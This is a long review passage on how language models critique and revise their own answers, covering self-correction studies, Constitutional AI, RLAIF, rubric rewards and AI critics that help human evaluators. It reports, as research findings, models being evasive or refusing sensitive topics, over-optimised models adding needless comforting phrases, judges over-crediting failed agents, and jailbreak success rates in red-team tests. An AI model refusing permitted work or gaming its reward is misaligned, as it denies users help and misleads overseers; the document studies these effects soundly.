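People improved under the same procedure. Their average accuracy on the explanation task rose from 83% to 88%, and their error on film reviews fell by 18%. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes helped. The prompt caused part of the models' trouble. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the team told the model to change an answer only if it could identify a specific error, revision still made the film ratings worse,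 but by less.

Tao and colleagues argue that rereading its own answer cannot make a model more certain of the right one, because rereading adds no information. This explains the film ratings well, since the text of a review doesn't determine whether its author gave the film a seven or an eight. It does not fit the logic problems, where the formula already determines which values work but the model may not have done all the checking on its first attempt. A second attempt can help there because the model does more computation, even when it gets no new information.

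Stronger models have less to gain from that extra computation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When the team used models to accept or reject answers, the models gained least from checking their own and most from checking those of a different model family. The team studied how models select answers, not how they revise them, but a model that tends to approve its own mistakes will struggle with both.

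The errors that strong models still make may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to revise only their wrong answers to 500 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% of the problems right and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 got 66% right and fixed 27% of its errors. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true rate could be between 6% and 35%, so the difference may be due to chance.

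A very accurate model can benefit from revising its answers, provided it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. At the rates Li measured, DeepSeek would lose accuracy overall if it did this to more than about 1% of its right answers, while the limit for GPT-3.5 was almost 14%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview stayed below DeepSeek's limit on the open-answer puzzles, where it changed about one right answer in 200 to a wrong one.

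### Why tests, tools and search change the result

A model can use outside information to tell which answers need work and how to fix them. If a program passes its tests, the model can leave it as it is, which lowers b. A failed test can show which input breaks the program, and a search result can supply a missing fact, both of which raise c.

To measure how much it helps to know which answers need work, Tao and colleagues told five models only whether their first answer to the explanation task was right. All five did better than when they revised unaided, by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Much of this gain came from keeping right answers, which the models now did at least 97% of the time. They were less successful at correcting wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B each corrected about 17%. Guessing among the three remaining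 options would have corrected 33%, so some models tended to repeat their original answer or choose another wrong one.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested one revision method, Reflexion, with and without outside tools. On a set of questions that require combining facts, Reflexion lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 69.5% without tools and raised it to 88.0% with them. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 67.6% without tools and rose to 89.9% with them.

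The contrast probably exaggerates the value of tools, because Reflexion was designed to use them. In the same tests, Self-Refine raised accuracy on the fact-combining questions to 85.5% without tools, and another method, CRITIC, lowered the mathematics score by nine points despite using them. Each test set had only about 100 questions. A tool helps when its output is relevant to the error and the model uses that output correctly.

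A program can't test essays or legal arguments, but a person can say what is missing from them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. When models revised their answers on their own over five turns, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and went from 29.5% to 31.3%. Some models improved more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

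The models could make the necessary changes but did not identify which ones were needed. Pass rates rose sharply when the models were told which requirements they had missed, with Claude Opus 4.1 going from 18.7% to 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had only the complete checklist, without feedback on its own answer. When models received feedback on half of the requirements, they fixed that half but continued to struggle with the rest.

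The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the scores, so it in effect told the models what would be scored. The experiment shows how well models follow specific requests, but a real critic would first have to work out what to request.

### When people write the critique and the model revises

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this harder part to people in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, a project on describing videos. They wanted captions of 200 to 400 words covering a clip's subjects, setting, movement and camera work. Writing one can take a person more than ten minutes. Models write fluently and quickly, but they confuse left with right and describe objects that are not in the clip.

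Annotators first label details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake or a change of focus. A model uses these labels to draft a caption, a person writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the draft. If the new caption still has errors, the person changes the critique and the model tries again. A reviewer then checks the critique and the final caption. Annotators found this faster and less tiring than writing captions themselves.

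The process produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and revision. Each set supplies a caption to imitate, a preference label (the revision is better than the draft) and an example critique. Because a person has approved the revision, the label is more reliable than one based on intrinsic self-correction, but producing it takes far more work than choosing between two answers. The team selected the top 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as filmmaking, and gave them a month of paid training.

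To find out which qualities of a critique matter, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the human critiques in three ways. If the correct critique is that a man is wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version says he is wearing blue, and the unconstructive version says only that he is not wearing white. The incomplete version leaves out a necessary correction. The team then trained a model on each set of data and used a standard measure of shared word sequences to compare its captions with reference captions. They also tested how often the model preferred the revised caption to the draft, where guessing would give 50%.

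| Critiques in the training data | Caption score | Preferred the revised caption |
|---|---|---|
| Human, after quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, before quality check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Human, made unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Human, made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Human, made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not shown the video | 10.9 | 44.5% |

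Inaccurate critiques did the most harm of the three, and training on them left the model slightly worse than chance at picking the better caption. Gemini's critiques were about as useful as the damaged human ones, even when it was given the video. A second person's check also made a large difference, although the annotators were already highly trained.

These scores are for models trained on the data, so they are indirect evidence about the revised captions. The reference captions also came from the process with human critiques, so the scores favour models trained on similar text. Still, the ranking supports using critiques that are correct, thorough and specific about the fix.

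Developers can also train a model to include a fix in its criticism. In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a model scores an answer against a criterion, explains the score, writes an edit instruction such as "insert a missing step before the conclusion", and then revises the answer. GPT-5 rated 73% of the revised answers as better than the originals and just under 7% as worse. However, GPT-5 had also written most of the training examples, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-5 rates highly.

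### When to stop revising

The simplest way to decide when to stop revising is to set the number of rounds in advance. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Self-Refine as stopping either after a set number of rounds or when the quality of the output levels off. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that a fixed number wastes effort on easy questions and may stop too early on hard ones. It proposes comparing the meaning of successive drafts and stopping when they barely differ.

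*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that a text changes quickly in the first few rounds and then only slightly. Stopping once the changes become small saves computing power but doesn't ensure a good answer, since a model can settle on a wrong one. Models that decide for themselves when to stop can also stop at wrong answers. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models typically stopped by the third or fourth turn, when fewer than a third of their answers passed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% less reasoning after its first turn, and in later turns it mostly confirmed what it had already written.

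Any benefit comes mostly from the early rounds of critique and revision. Tao and colleagues tried up to five rounds on the explanation task, and the gains fell to almost nothing after the first. More rounds helped no more when a second model supplied the answer to revise, except for one initial gain when that model was the stronger of the two.

The revision formula gives a more principled rule, which is to revise an answer only if the expected repair outweighs the expected damage. With b = 0.05 and c = 0.15, this means revising only answers with less than a 75% chance of being right. If the chance is 60%, revision raises it by 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the chance is 90%, revision lowers it by 0.03. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) also accounts for the resources each round uses, so a small expected gain may not justify another round.

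Applying the rule requires estimates of b, c and the chance that each answer is right. Wu and colleagues estimated that chance by asking a checking model for eight verdicts on every answer. They estimated b and c from up to 300 pairs of answers from before and after revision, labelled as right or wrong. An answer key or a set of tests can supply those labels for mathematics and code, but a person would have to supply them for open-ended tasks. Deciding when to stop may therefore require some human judgement, even when the revision itself is done without human help.

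When Wu and colleagues tested the stopping rule under favourable conditions, five rounds of revision raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 74.0% to 87.5%, and the rule raised it to 84.5%. In a stress test with mismatched prompts, five rounds cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%, while accuracy with the rule was 72.2%. That is not clearly better than leaving the answers unrevised, so in this test the rule mainly prevented damage.

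The rule failed when the checking model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In a stress test with a Llama model, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3% even with the rule. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a cautious fallback that keeps the existing answer unless a new one wins at least five more of the eight verdicts. With the same weak checker, the fallback held accuracy at 79.3%. But it gained less when revision worked well, reaching 81.0% under the favourable conditions, compared with 87.5% after five full rounds.

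## Training on revisions and AI labels instead of human labels

A revision that makes an answer worse normally affects one user, but if a developer trains on it, the model learns the mistake. In 2022, Anthropic accepted this risk for harmful requests. The risk was small there because a model trained only to be helpful usually gives harmful answers to such requests, so revision has few good answers to spoil. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which first trains a model on its own revisions and then replaces some of the human labels in RLHF with labels from a model.

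### From a harmful answer to a training example

The team started with a model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness. For the harmful requests, they reused prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, in which crowdworkers tried to get Anthropic's models to say harmful things.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model agrees and recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. It then receives a pre-written instruction to identify ways its answer is harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal, among other faults. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the revision, the model advises strongly against the hack and warns that it could get the user into legal trouble.

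Bai and colleagues call such a pair of instructions a principle, and the full list a constitution. They wrote 16 principles for this stage. Many overlap and describe harm in general terms, while others target a particular kind of harm. Each prompt goes through four rounds. In each round, the program draws a principle at random, and the model uses it to criticise and revise its latest answer. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the team added examples of both to its instructions.

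Each training example consists of the original prompt and a revision, without the harmful answer or the critique. A new model, trained so far only to predict text, learns to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 in total for 182,831 prompts. The training data also includes about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, to keep the new model useful.

The first round of revision made most of the improvement. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this answer as perfect. The fourth says that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned a child, and the model removes the point about the law. Across many prompts, a reward model trained on human labels scored each round of revisions higher than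 the last for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness.

### How a model's probabilities become labels

The second stage follows RLHF, except that a model supplies the harmlessness labels. The model trained on revisions answers each harmful prompt twice. An AI rater then reads the conversation, the two answers (marked A and B), and a principle for choosing between them. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The team wrote 16 principles for this stage too, and again drew one at random for each comparison.

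The team reads the probabilities the rater gives to "A" and "B" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. If A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.15, the rescaled figures are 0.75 and 0.25. A soft label keeps the 0.75, while a hard label would record only that A is better.

Soft labels limit how far apart the reward model places the two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it matches a label of p exactly when

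r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.75, the difference is 1.1. For a hard label of 1, no finite difference is enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better. They suspect this is because the rater's probabilities were fairly accurate, meaning that answers it favoured with 75% probability were better about 75% of the time.

The team also tried having the rater reason step by step before choosing. On 438 comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, this made large models much more accurate, nearly matching reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the rater usually names the answer it prefers at the end of its reasoning, so the probability it then assigns is close to 0 or 1, and the soft label is nearly the same as a hard one.

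To fix this, the team clamped the probabilities, replacing anything above 0.6 with 0.6 and anything below 0.4 with 0.4. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to a difference of only 0.4, so clamping preserves the rater's choice but discards most of its confidence. The team chose the limits by trial, finding that 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly and 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

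The reward model is trained on both these harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual, starting from the model trained on revisions. That model already gives mostly harmless answers, so reinforcement learning needs less exploration.

### What people still contributed

Bai and colleagues' description of the list of principles as the "only human oversight" in the method is true only of the harmlessness labels.

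| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revisions, 16 for comparisons | None |
| Harmful prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | None |
| Harmlessness labels | None | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness labels | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | None |

People still made 43% of the labels that trained the reward model. Human labels also influenced training indirectly, because the helpful model that wrote every critique and revision had been trained with RLHF. The AI raters that reasoned step by step also had hand-written examples to follow.

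The saving was still large, since crowdworkers would have charged about $238,000 for the harmlessness labels at the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues calculated. A developer also saves each time the goal changes. To apply a new definition of harm, the developer can rewrite a principle and run the rater again instead of collecting new human labels, as RLHF requires.

The principles therefore affect the model much more than any single label does, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose them ad hoc for research. They say a larger group of stakeholders should develop such principles in future. They also warn that a developer who needs less human feedback may release a model before people have observed it enough to notice its faults.

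### What crowdworkers thought of the results

Crowdworkers tested the models by chatting with them and picking the better of two models' answers to each message. The team turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The model trained only on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than the one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either.

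Reinforcement learning with AI labels improved the model considerably, making it more harmless than any of the others. At a given level of helpfulness, it was also less harmful than the models trained on human labels. Anthropic's earlier models had often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, but this one explained its objections and was almost never evasive. Having the rater reason before labeling made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

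However, the comparison with human labels was uneven. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, which probably taught the model to be evasive. For the final tests, it told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Crowdworkers therefore judged the model trained on human labels by a standard that its labels didn't reflect, and part of the AI labels' advantage may come from better instructions. On a separate scale of absolute harmfulness, both kinds of training made models progressively less harmful.

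AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation, the problem behind the abusive gymnastics summary. With too much training, the model became harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Using all 16 principles across the labels, instead of the same one for every label, also made the reward model more robust. An AI rater can apply a corrected principle to every comparison, but in this case people had to read the answers to notice that a principle needed correcting.

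### Whether the critiques were necessary

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models produced more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first, but large models showed no noticeable difference. This agrees with Saunders and colleagues' finding that, for summaries, critiques worked better than direct revision only if the model could choose among several.

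In samples from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, some critiques were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. This is probably because the revision instruction already specified what to remove, and the change a harmful answer needed was so obvious that the details of the critique hardly mattered.

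Constitutional AI kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and reveal subtler harms. The transparency reason is weak if the model would have written much the same revision without the critique, because the critique then does not explain the change. Constitutional AI is the best-known use of self-critique in training, but its results support written principles and AI labels more than they support critiques.

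### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed the labels, the instructions and the starting model at once. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the labels. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with labels made by a model. The Google team took answer pairs that people had already labelled in OpenAI's collection of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless conversations. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels for the same pairs from Google's PaLM 2.

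The rater was the largest version of PaLM 2, and the model being trained was the smallest. Raters tend to favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so the team showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Human evaluators then ranked the finished models' answers. The table shows how often they preferred the first model in each comparison. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

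| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Labels from a small rater against baseline | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from a small rater against baseline | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the table is statistically significant. For harmless conversation, evaluators judged each answer separately and rated 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The gap between AI and human labels is significant here, but the human labels were Anthropic's, from the years when its instructions favoured evasive answers. The result shows only that PaLM 2's labels worked better than that set. Evaluators in this test also had no reason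 to mark down an empty refusal.

PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's project, but the comparison favors the model because the team had kept only pairs where the human evaluator was highly confident, and those are presumably easier. Even with the best instructions, agreement was lower for helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (72%).

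Labels don't seem to need to be very accurate. The small rater agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, where guessing would give 50%, yet its labels produced almost as good a model. As with human labels, random errors matter less in a large dataset, so a weak rater can still be useful if its errors aren't systematic. In another test, however, more accurate labels produced a significantly better model.

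Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two gave no improvement over human labels alone, though the researchers believe other ways of combining them might.

Their method still used human work. People had written the Reddit posts, the crowdworkers' side of the conversations, and the summaries used to train the summarisation baseline. The team also compared the rater's choices with 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task to find the best instructions for it. A developer starting on a new task would need a similar set of labels to check whether the rater was reliable.

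### Models that reward themselves

The last row of the table comes from a simpler version without a reward model. A reward model learns from the early answers of the model in training, and becomes less reliable as those answers change. In the simpler version, the rater reads each new answer during training and scores it from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the rater's probabilities:

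score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the rater gives probabilities of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the weighted average is 7.7. The team rescales this average to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. For summaries, evaluators preferred this method to training on the same small rater's labels in 60% of comparisons. Its drawback is that the rater must run throughout training, while labels are made only once.

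In the helpfulness experiment, the model being trained started out identical to the model that rated its answers. It therefore improved using only its own judgement, and evaluators preferred the trained model to the original in 66% of comparisons. This is possible because a model does not always write the answer that it would rate highest. Training makes it do so more often, but the reward contains no information that the rater lacked.

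*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) calls schemes in which a model generates its own training rewards "self-rewarding". In a "meta-rewarding" scheme, the model also judges its own judgements. This lets the developer train the judge too, but the second judgement comes from the same model and may contain the same errors. Lee and colleagues kept the rater fixed in their experiment, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model repeatedly trains on ratings from a judge that is also changing.

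### Constitutional AI in small models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method with Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters; Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion. The model criticised and revised its answers to Anthropic's red-team prompts, and learned from 10,000 of the resulting conversations. GPT-4o then compared new answers in pairs and chose one from each, and the model trained on about 5,000 of these choices without a separate reward model.

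Attacks designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded 71% of the time before training and 42% afterwards. The average helpfulness score fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the drop came in the second turn of a conversation, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first.

Zhang also reports "model collapse", the decay of models trained repeatedly on model-written text. Some answers ended by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had learned to imitate by repeating sentences. This looks more like a fault in the data than a general decay, and removing the emojis before training might have prevented it, although Zhang did not test that. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the result as a case of collapse in smaller models.

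Zhang concludes that only larger models can improve themselves. Testing one small model can't establish this, especially since a much larger model supplied the labels. The experiment does show that an unchecked fault in the revisions can pass into the finished model.

The benefit of critique and revision depends on more than model size. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested the method on several small models that had first been made less likely to refuse harmful requests. Two models based on Llama improved the most, and the one trained for reasoning produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mainly because their critiques failed to identify the harm. Llama 3.1 often identified it but then added a warning and left the harmful content in place. All of the models scored well on a multiple-choice safety test, so a model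 that recognises harm in a test may still miss it in its own answers.

### Reward models that write critiques

An AI rater can also explain its verdict. DeepSeek developed this idea into self-principled critique tuning, in which a reward model writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Unlike a fixed constitution, which has to cover every prompt, these principles can be specific to the prompt. They might concern imagery for a poem, or whether the code runs for a program.

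Writing its own principles for judging answers does not reliably make a model a better judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2-27B, without training either model further. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% when the team kept only those that had led to the right verdict. Gemma's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with filtered ones, but on a second test its own principles did not help. The filter used the correct verdicts, so the gains from filtering show that good principles help, but not that a model can identify them by itself.

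DeepSeek therefore trained Gemma to write better ones. In the first step, a larger DeepSeek model wrote principles, critiques and scores for answers with known labels. The team discarded attempts that reached the wrong verdict, along with cases that the larger model always got right, and trained Gemma on the rest. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of

- 1 if Gemma gave the best answer the highest score,
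- −1 if it did not.

For a single answer, the model had to match a known score. The reward does not depend on whether the critique is true, a weakness that Wang and colleagues later studied in other reward models.

A reward model of this kind can judge the same answers several times with different principles and add up the scores. If one answer scores 7, 6 and 8, and another scores 6, 8 and 5, the first wins by 21 to 19. DeepSeek also trained a second reward model to predict which judgements were reliable, so that DeepSeek could count only the half it rated most reliable. The table shows average results over four sets of tests.

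| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B as an AI judge | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B trained to give only a number | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek's model, one judgement | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek's model, 32 judgements | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek's model, best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o as an AI judge | 71.3 |

The principles contributed to this result, since removing them lowered the score for one judgement from 69.9 to 67.5. But the ordinary reward model did better on answers that could be checked for correctness, scoring 66.7 against 59.8 for a single judgement by DeepSeek's model. Writing principles and critiques also takes much longer than returning a number, which Liu and colleagues say limits large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They tested how well the model judged answers, but not whether it could be used to train a better language model.

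Reinforcement learning used 237,000 examples with known answers or existing preference labels, although the method's name suggests that the model works from its own judgement. Some of these labels came from people and others from models. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback, and DeepSeek had to relabel part of it because of poor quality. The human contribution to such a mixture has become hard to measure, because teams treat AI labels from other teams as correct answers.

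Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used Kimi K2's judgements of its own answers to train it in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs. The critic applies general criteria, such as clarity and an objective tone, and rules against tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question. Human annotators wrote further criteria for some kinds of request.

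Moonshot first taught the critic with existing preference data. During training, it kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, in the hope of also improving its judgement of writing. These tasks give the critic outside evidence, but that evidence is of little use for judging whether a story is good.

The criteria also rewarded direct answers and discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong", so Moonshot warned that K2 might sound too certain about ambiguous questions. People had written this preference for directness into the criteria, and the critic applied it to every answer.

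### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly break such criteria down into a rubric, a checklist for one particular request. An AI judge scores the answer on each item, and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score on an item, between 0 and 1, and w is the item's weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses this formula to train models that write research reports. If an answer scores 1 on an item with weight 5, 0.5 on an item with weight 3, and 1 on an item with weight 1, its rubric reward is 7.5 / 9, or about 0.83. The rubric reward makes up half of the total reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool.

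A rubric narrows the judge's task from forming an overall opinion of a report to checking specific items, such as whether it gives the date of the ruling. Like a critique, however, a rubric covers only the points it lists.

Models often write the rubrics as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a question and a reference answer to write criteria in four groups. Essential items cover facts or safety checks without which an answer fails, important items cover reasoning and completeness, and optional items cover style. The fourth group lists common mistakes. The reference answer partly replaces human labels, because it shows the model what a good answer contains.

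*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write a rubric for itself and then an answer that should satisfy it. A model can earn a high reward by setting itself a few trivial criteria, so the method adds a reward for format and a second rubric from an existing collection. The answer has to satisfy both rubrics, which indirectly encourages the model to write criteria like those in the collection. A developer can set the weight of the second rubric to zero so that the model trains only on its own criteria, but there would then be no outside check on whether those criteria were any good.

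Real outcomes can also help keep a rubric accurate. Quinn and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite a rubric for judging AI agents, using records of tasks on which the agents had verifiably succeeded or failed. On simulated customer-service tasks, the share of failures that the judge wrongly passed fell from 17.3% with a general rubric to 11.5%. The team describes this as roughly half as many, but the reduction is a third, a difference of three cases. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

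### Which labels are still human

Developers say more about who writes the principles than about who makes the labels. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new 20,000-word constitution for its Claude models. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic discusses how the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Anthropic explains its reasons at length in the new constitution, whereas the 2022 principles were short instructions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour.

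Fortune also reports that Claude still criticises and revises its own answers in training, "rather than relying solely on human feedback". The word "solely" implies that Anthropic still uses some human feedback, but the report doesn't specify how much or for which qualities. In 2022, the company published exact label counts, and humans provided the labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. These accounts give no comparable count for the current models, so they don't show whether that division still holds.

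Moonshot's description of Kimi K2 is more specific about the kinds of work people did, though it gives no totals either. People wrote the first safety prompts and some of the criteria, and human annotation contributed to the examples K2 imitated before reinforcement learning. The model made the pairwise judgements in its self-critique stage.

The Swiss AI Initiative also used written principles, aligning its model Apertus with ones based on Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. AI models have also helped write such principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

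## What critiques do for human evaluators

When a person still makes the judgement, a critique is useful if it points out a real flaw that the person would have missed. Saunders and colleagues tested this with the critic they had trained on summaries, and OpenAI tried the same idea on code two years later. In both cases, people reported more flaws with a critic's help. It is much less clear that this help improves preference labels, or that a model trained on those labels would be better.

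### Summaries judged with and without help

Each evaluator received a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary that answered the question. They were asked to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, with no time limit, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. The passages were longer than any in the critic's training data, because the team wanted a task where help would make a visible difference.

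The summaries came from three sources:

- the model that also wrote the critiques,
- a person who answered the question honestly,
- the same person, this time deliberately hiding a flaw that would be hard to spot.

Half of the evaluators worked without critiques. The others saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by its displayed estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. With three kinds of summary, this made six conditions. For each question, six evaluators who had never seen the passage each worked in a different condition.

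Evaluators working alone criticised 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques to help them, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Across all three kinds of summary, assisted evaluators wrote about 50% more critiques. Minor flaws and omissions accounted for most of the increase, but evaluators also reported more inaccuracies and more major and critical flaws.

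Most of the assisted evaluators' critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15% of those they copied. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted evaluators wrote in total. Since assisted evaluators had only about 50% more critiques overall, they must have written fewer of their own.

### Whether the extra flaws were real

A person who sees eight criticisms may accept some bad ones, so a rise from 54% to 78% could reflect suggestibility as well as better judgement. To check this, the people who had planted the hidden flaws described each one, then looked at whether the evaluators had found it and whether their other critiques were valid.

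Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of critiques that the flaw's author considered valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

But if the share of valid critiques stays the same while the total grows, the number of invalid ones grows too. These figures imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.39 with it. Help made evaluators more thorough but no better at telling real flaws from false ones, and they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

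The check also applied only to the deliberately misleading summaries, where one person, the person who wrote the flaw, decided what was valid. Nobody verified the additional criticisms of the model's own summaries this way, so the result for planted flaws is better evidence than the better-known rise to 78%.

### Time per summary and time per flaw

Seeing critiques did not make evaluators faster. The table shows an earlier trial in which Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques that evaluators saw. The last column gives the time per critique that evaluators wrote themselves.

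| Model critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques written per summary | Minutes per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

With eight critiques, evaluators spent the same time on each summary and reported more flaws. In the main experiment they took slightly longer, as each additional critique was associated with about an extra minute of work. A developer paying evaluators by the hour would get more thorough judgements for the same money.

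People need only about ten minutes to judge a summary, so there was little time to save. Showing quotations from the passage with each critique saved just under a minute. Highlighting the phrases that the critique and the passage shared saved almost as much.

Other work reports a large saving by a different measure, the time per marked error. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a model mark likely errors in translations before people checked them, which cut this time from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality. By the same measure, eight critiques cut the time in the table by 44%, although the evaluators finished no sooner. In the translation study, leaving out translations that the model rated as probably correct gave a more direct saving, reducing the annotation budget by almost another 25%.

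### CriticGPT and paid code reviewers

CriticGPT was tested on a harder task and compared with more experienced people. The contractors who reviewed code could run it, consult reference manuals and decline a task. McAleese and colleagues still found that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

Contractors working alone found fewer bugs than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. The team expects that better reviewers could outperform the models, but these contractors came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data, so for that work the critic was better at finding bugs than a second contractor.

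In the assisted condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already in the form. They mostly filtered its comments, keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often edited a comment or added a new one.

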